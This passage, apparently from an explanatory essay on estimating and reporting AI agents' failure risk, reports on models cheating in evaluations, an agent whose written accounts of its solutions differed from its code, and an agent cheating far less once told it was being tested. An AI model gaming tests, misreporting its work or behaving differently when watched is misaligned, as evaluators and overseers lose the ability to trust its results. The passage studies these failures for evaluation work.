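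Incident reports can suggest which situations to add to an agent's tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts, 622 of which involved destructive actions. A language model sorted the posts, and nobody has verified the events. The collection can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well and never led to a post.

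### Failures that nobody notices

A clean record may also mean that the evaluator missed something. If a checker catches only half of an agent's failures, 1,000 apparently clean migrations support an average risk of about 0.2% and a 95th percentile of about 0.6%, twice the earlier figures. If the checker can't detect a certain kind of failure, the clean record is no evidence about that kind. For example, a program that counts the rows in each table after a migration won't detect that the dates in them have changed.

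Cheating is especially hard to count because successful cheating looks like legitimate success. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. If an agent exploits a flaw in a test, the evaluator may credit it with an ability it doesn't have. NIST, the US standards agency, used software to search old test records and had people confirm each case of successful cheating it found. NIST still warned that the software may have missed some cases, and that its figures show detections rather than any model's true behaviour.

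Human readers can make mistakes in both directions. When peralice skimmed the runs that Goodhart Labs' grading software had marked as cheating, they looked like false alarms. A closer look showed that Fable's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into computer tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The aim is to avoid relying on human inspectors or AI judges, since both can be unreliable. The count is dependable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may find others. Evaluators could also use planted failures to test their reviewers. If a reviewer catches 45 out of 50, readers know roughly how far to trust that reviewer's report of no failures, at least for failures similar to the planted ones.

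### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it will in use. In one environment designed to tempt agents, peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

This was a few days' work on one unusual environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a standard test could measure the wrong rate very precisely. A thousand more runs with the extra line would make the 7% estimate more certain but would not help estimate the 34%. Young's hidden coin presents the same problem, because no amount of data from one place could answer a question about another. The evaluator needs a different source of evidence, such as records of real use or tests that closely resemble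 it.

### From failure rates to harm

A failure rate is also only one part of a risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends risk modelling, which traces scenarios from a hazard to a harm and estimates their likelihood and severity, as a probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor does. The paper found that public attempts to estimate AI risks, including those by leading developers, mostly measured capabilities. Evaluators would still need to put those capability scores into a risk model to estimate the risk.

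In the migration example, suppose the agent skips the backup check in 20% of tests, and 1% of customers have no backup. If the two are unrelated, the script destroys data in 0.2% of migrations. But if the agent skips the check mainly for small customers, who are also the least likely to have backups, the figure could be as high as 1%. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

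They also looked at how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations manage risk. All five combine numerical estimates with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. The migration tool's developer could do the same by preventing the script from starting until a separate program has found a usable backup, and the agent's 20% estimate would then hardly matter.

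*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the methods that reactor analysts use. Those analysts can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but an AI model has no such parts and may fail in new ways. Assessors therefore trace how the system's abilities, knowledge and access could lead to harm in society. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is rarely enough history to justify exact figures. They also record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook turns the estimates into a report card.

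Broad bands prevent false precision, but they can mislead when an estimate falls near an edge. After 1,000 clean tests, the average risk is 0.0998%, at the top of a band from 0.01% to 0.1%, while the 95th percentile is well inside the next band. A band for the average also looks the same for the bad network and the unchecked backup, so a reader would need the written assumptions to learn that somebody could check for the backup.

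### Intervals and the strength of knowledge

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose reporting uncertainty due to randomness separately from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to ignorance. They first examined earlier studies of bias in hiring software. Of 28 sets of results, 21 gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary, and an initial review found no study that formally expressed epistemic uncertainty.

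In their own example, the language model GritLM ranks the CVs of equally qualified white and Black men. For each job, they divided the selection rate of the less-selected group by that of the more-selected group, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Under a traditional legal rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as discrimination. Another common cutoff, based on statistical significance, is about 0.67.

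| Cutoff for discrimination | Share of rankings that discriminate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55.41% | 54.11% to 56.70% |
| 0.67 | 20.72% | 19.67% to 21.75% |

Sampling error is about one percentage point either way with each cutoff, while the choice of cutoff changes the result by about 35 points. Wilson and colleagues combine the two rows into an interval probability, which puts the chance of harm between 19.67% and 56.70%. Alongside the interval, they rate the knowledge behind the estimate as weak because the experiment greatly simplified how employers use such software.

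The interval shows clearly that more data of the same kind won't help. But its two ends come from different definitions of harm, and no experiment can determine which definition a society should adopt. A reader who thinks the legal rule is right should use the first row and ignore the interval. Evaluators should therefore state which disagreement makes an interval wide, so that readers know whether resolving it requires research or a decision.

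Wilson and colleagues also designed an AI Risk Report Card, but nobody has tested whether it is useful yet. It has separate boxes for severity, randomness and ignorance, plus an overall rating. Their sample card gives only the range from 54.11% to 56.70% and describes the dispute over definitions in words, so a hurried reader could miss that a different cutoff gives about 21%. It rates the risk "very high" because the harm is moderate and the uncertainty is high. That rating combines severity and uncertainty, which call for different responses. A manager might reduce severe harm by limiting the software's use and reduce ignorance by paying for a better study.

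Sometimes evaluators know too little to give even a range. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) uses "ignorance" in a narrower sense than usual, for cases where analysts don't know the possible outcomes or mechanisms well enough to set limits. An evaluator who has tested only single agents may know this little about teams of thousands. Describing that gap in words is better than reporting a range from 0% to 100%, which looks like a measurement.

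A report on the migration agent could then look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 1,000 migrations in 25 scenarios, no failures detected |
| Risk for similar migrations | Average 0.1% and 95th percentile 0.3% if every run is independent |
| Risk in a new scenario | Average 3.7% and 95th percentile 11% if behaviour depends only on the scenario |
| Detection | Reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted failures |
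| What someone can check before each migration | Whether a recent backup exists |
| Not tested | Several agents sharing one database; customers' live systems |

Developers often organize their reports by threat instead. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol describes the two models' risks and safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, goes through it threat by threat, from biological weapons to cyberattacks to self-improving AI. This arrangement shows what could go wrong, but it doesn't separate randomness from ignorance. A developer would have to do that within each threat, for instance by stating which doubts further tests could resolve.

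### Should a limit apply to the average or to a percentile?

Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators compare risk-modelling results with limits set in advance. Somebody then has to decide which number to compare. Suppose the limit is 0.2% per migration, and two agents apply for approval.

| | No failures in 1,000 tests | 100 failures in 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
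| 95th percentile | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| 30 or more failures in the next 10,000 migrations | 6% | Less than 1 in 500,000 |

Both agents pass if the limit applies to the average. If it applies to the 95th percentile, only the agent with 100 failures passes, because the other agent, which has never failed, has had much less testing. Another 500 tests without a failure would bring that agent's 95th percentile down to 0.2%.

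When no test has failed and the number of tests is large, the 95th percentile is about three times the average, so a limit of 0.1% on the average is nearly the same rule as a limit of 0.3% on the percentile. The choice between them matters more when agents have failed some tests or when the evaluator has other kinds of evidence.

A limit on the percentile has the advantage of encouraging developers to test more, but analysts can change a percentile by modelling the same hazard differently, as in earthquake studies. A limit on the average avoids this problem. However, the average is the same for the two agents in the table, even though a company that could survive 10 ruined databases but not 30 would strongly prefer the agent with 100 failures.

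Such a company could require an average risk below 0.2% and, to limit the outcome it fears, a chance below 1% of 30 or more failures in 10,000 migrations. The agent with the clean record would fail the second requirement and the other agent would pass. Like the average risk, this chance stays the same if someone merely relabels ignorance as randomness, but it does depend on which unknown facts the migrations share. The company can then use the percentile to guide its testing budget, much as US nuclear staff examine the whole distribution more closely when the mean is close to a guideline.

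### How people hear the two kinds

Fox and Ulkumen found that English speakers tend to write "I am 90% sure" when the doubt is about their own knowledge, and "I think there's a 90% chance" when they attribute it to chance. Listeners make the same association. To help people read its report correctly, an agent could write "I'm 99% sure that a backup exists" for doubt about its own knowledge and "there's a 1% chance that the connection will drop" for randomness.

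The wording may also affect how willing people are to take the risk. In an experiment by Brun and Teigen that Fox and Ulkumen describe, participants preferred to guess the roll of a die, the sex of a child or the result of a football match before the event rather than after it, even though they had the same amount of information both times.

This reluctance depends on whether people notice their ignorance. When researchers had one group price a bet on an urn with known contents and another group price a bet on an urn with unknown contents, the preference for known odds shrank or disappeared. Most managers see a report on one agent at a time, so they may not notice that an estimate rests on little evidence unless evaluators say so in the report.

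Evaluators who rely on expert judgment also have to account for overconfidence, which can depend on the type of question. In a study by Ronis and Yates, people claimed complete certainty more than 15 times as often about general-knowledge questions as about upcoming basketball games, and they were more overconfident about the general-knowledge questions. Other studies found that people overestimate the chance that each of their answers is right but underestimate how many they got right in total. An evaluator could therefore ask an expert both how sure they are that one database has a backup and how many of a hundred similar databases would have one. A large gap between the two answers would show that the estimate needs more work.

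In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 participants answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Both phrases express a lack of knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a warning about chance. A closer test would warn people either about the AI's lack of knowledge or about chance before a migration, and record how many look for a backup.
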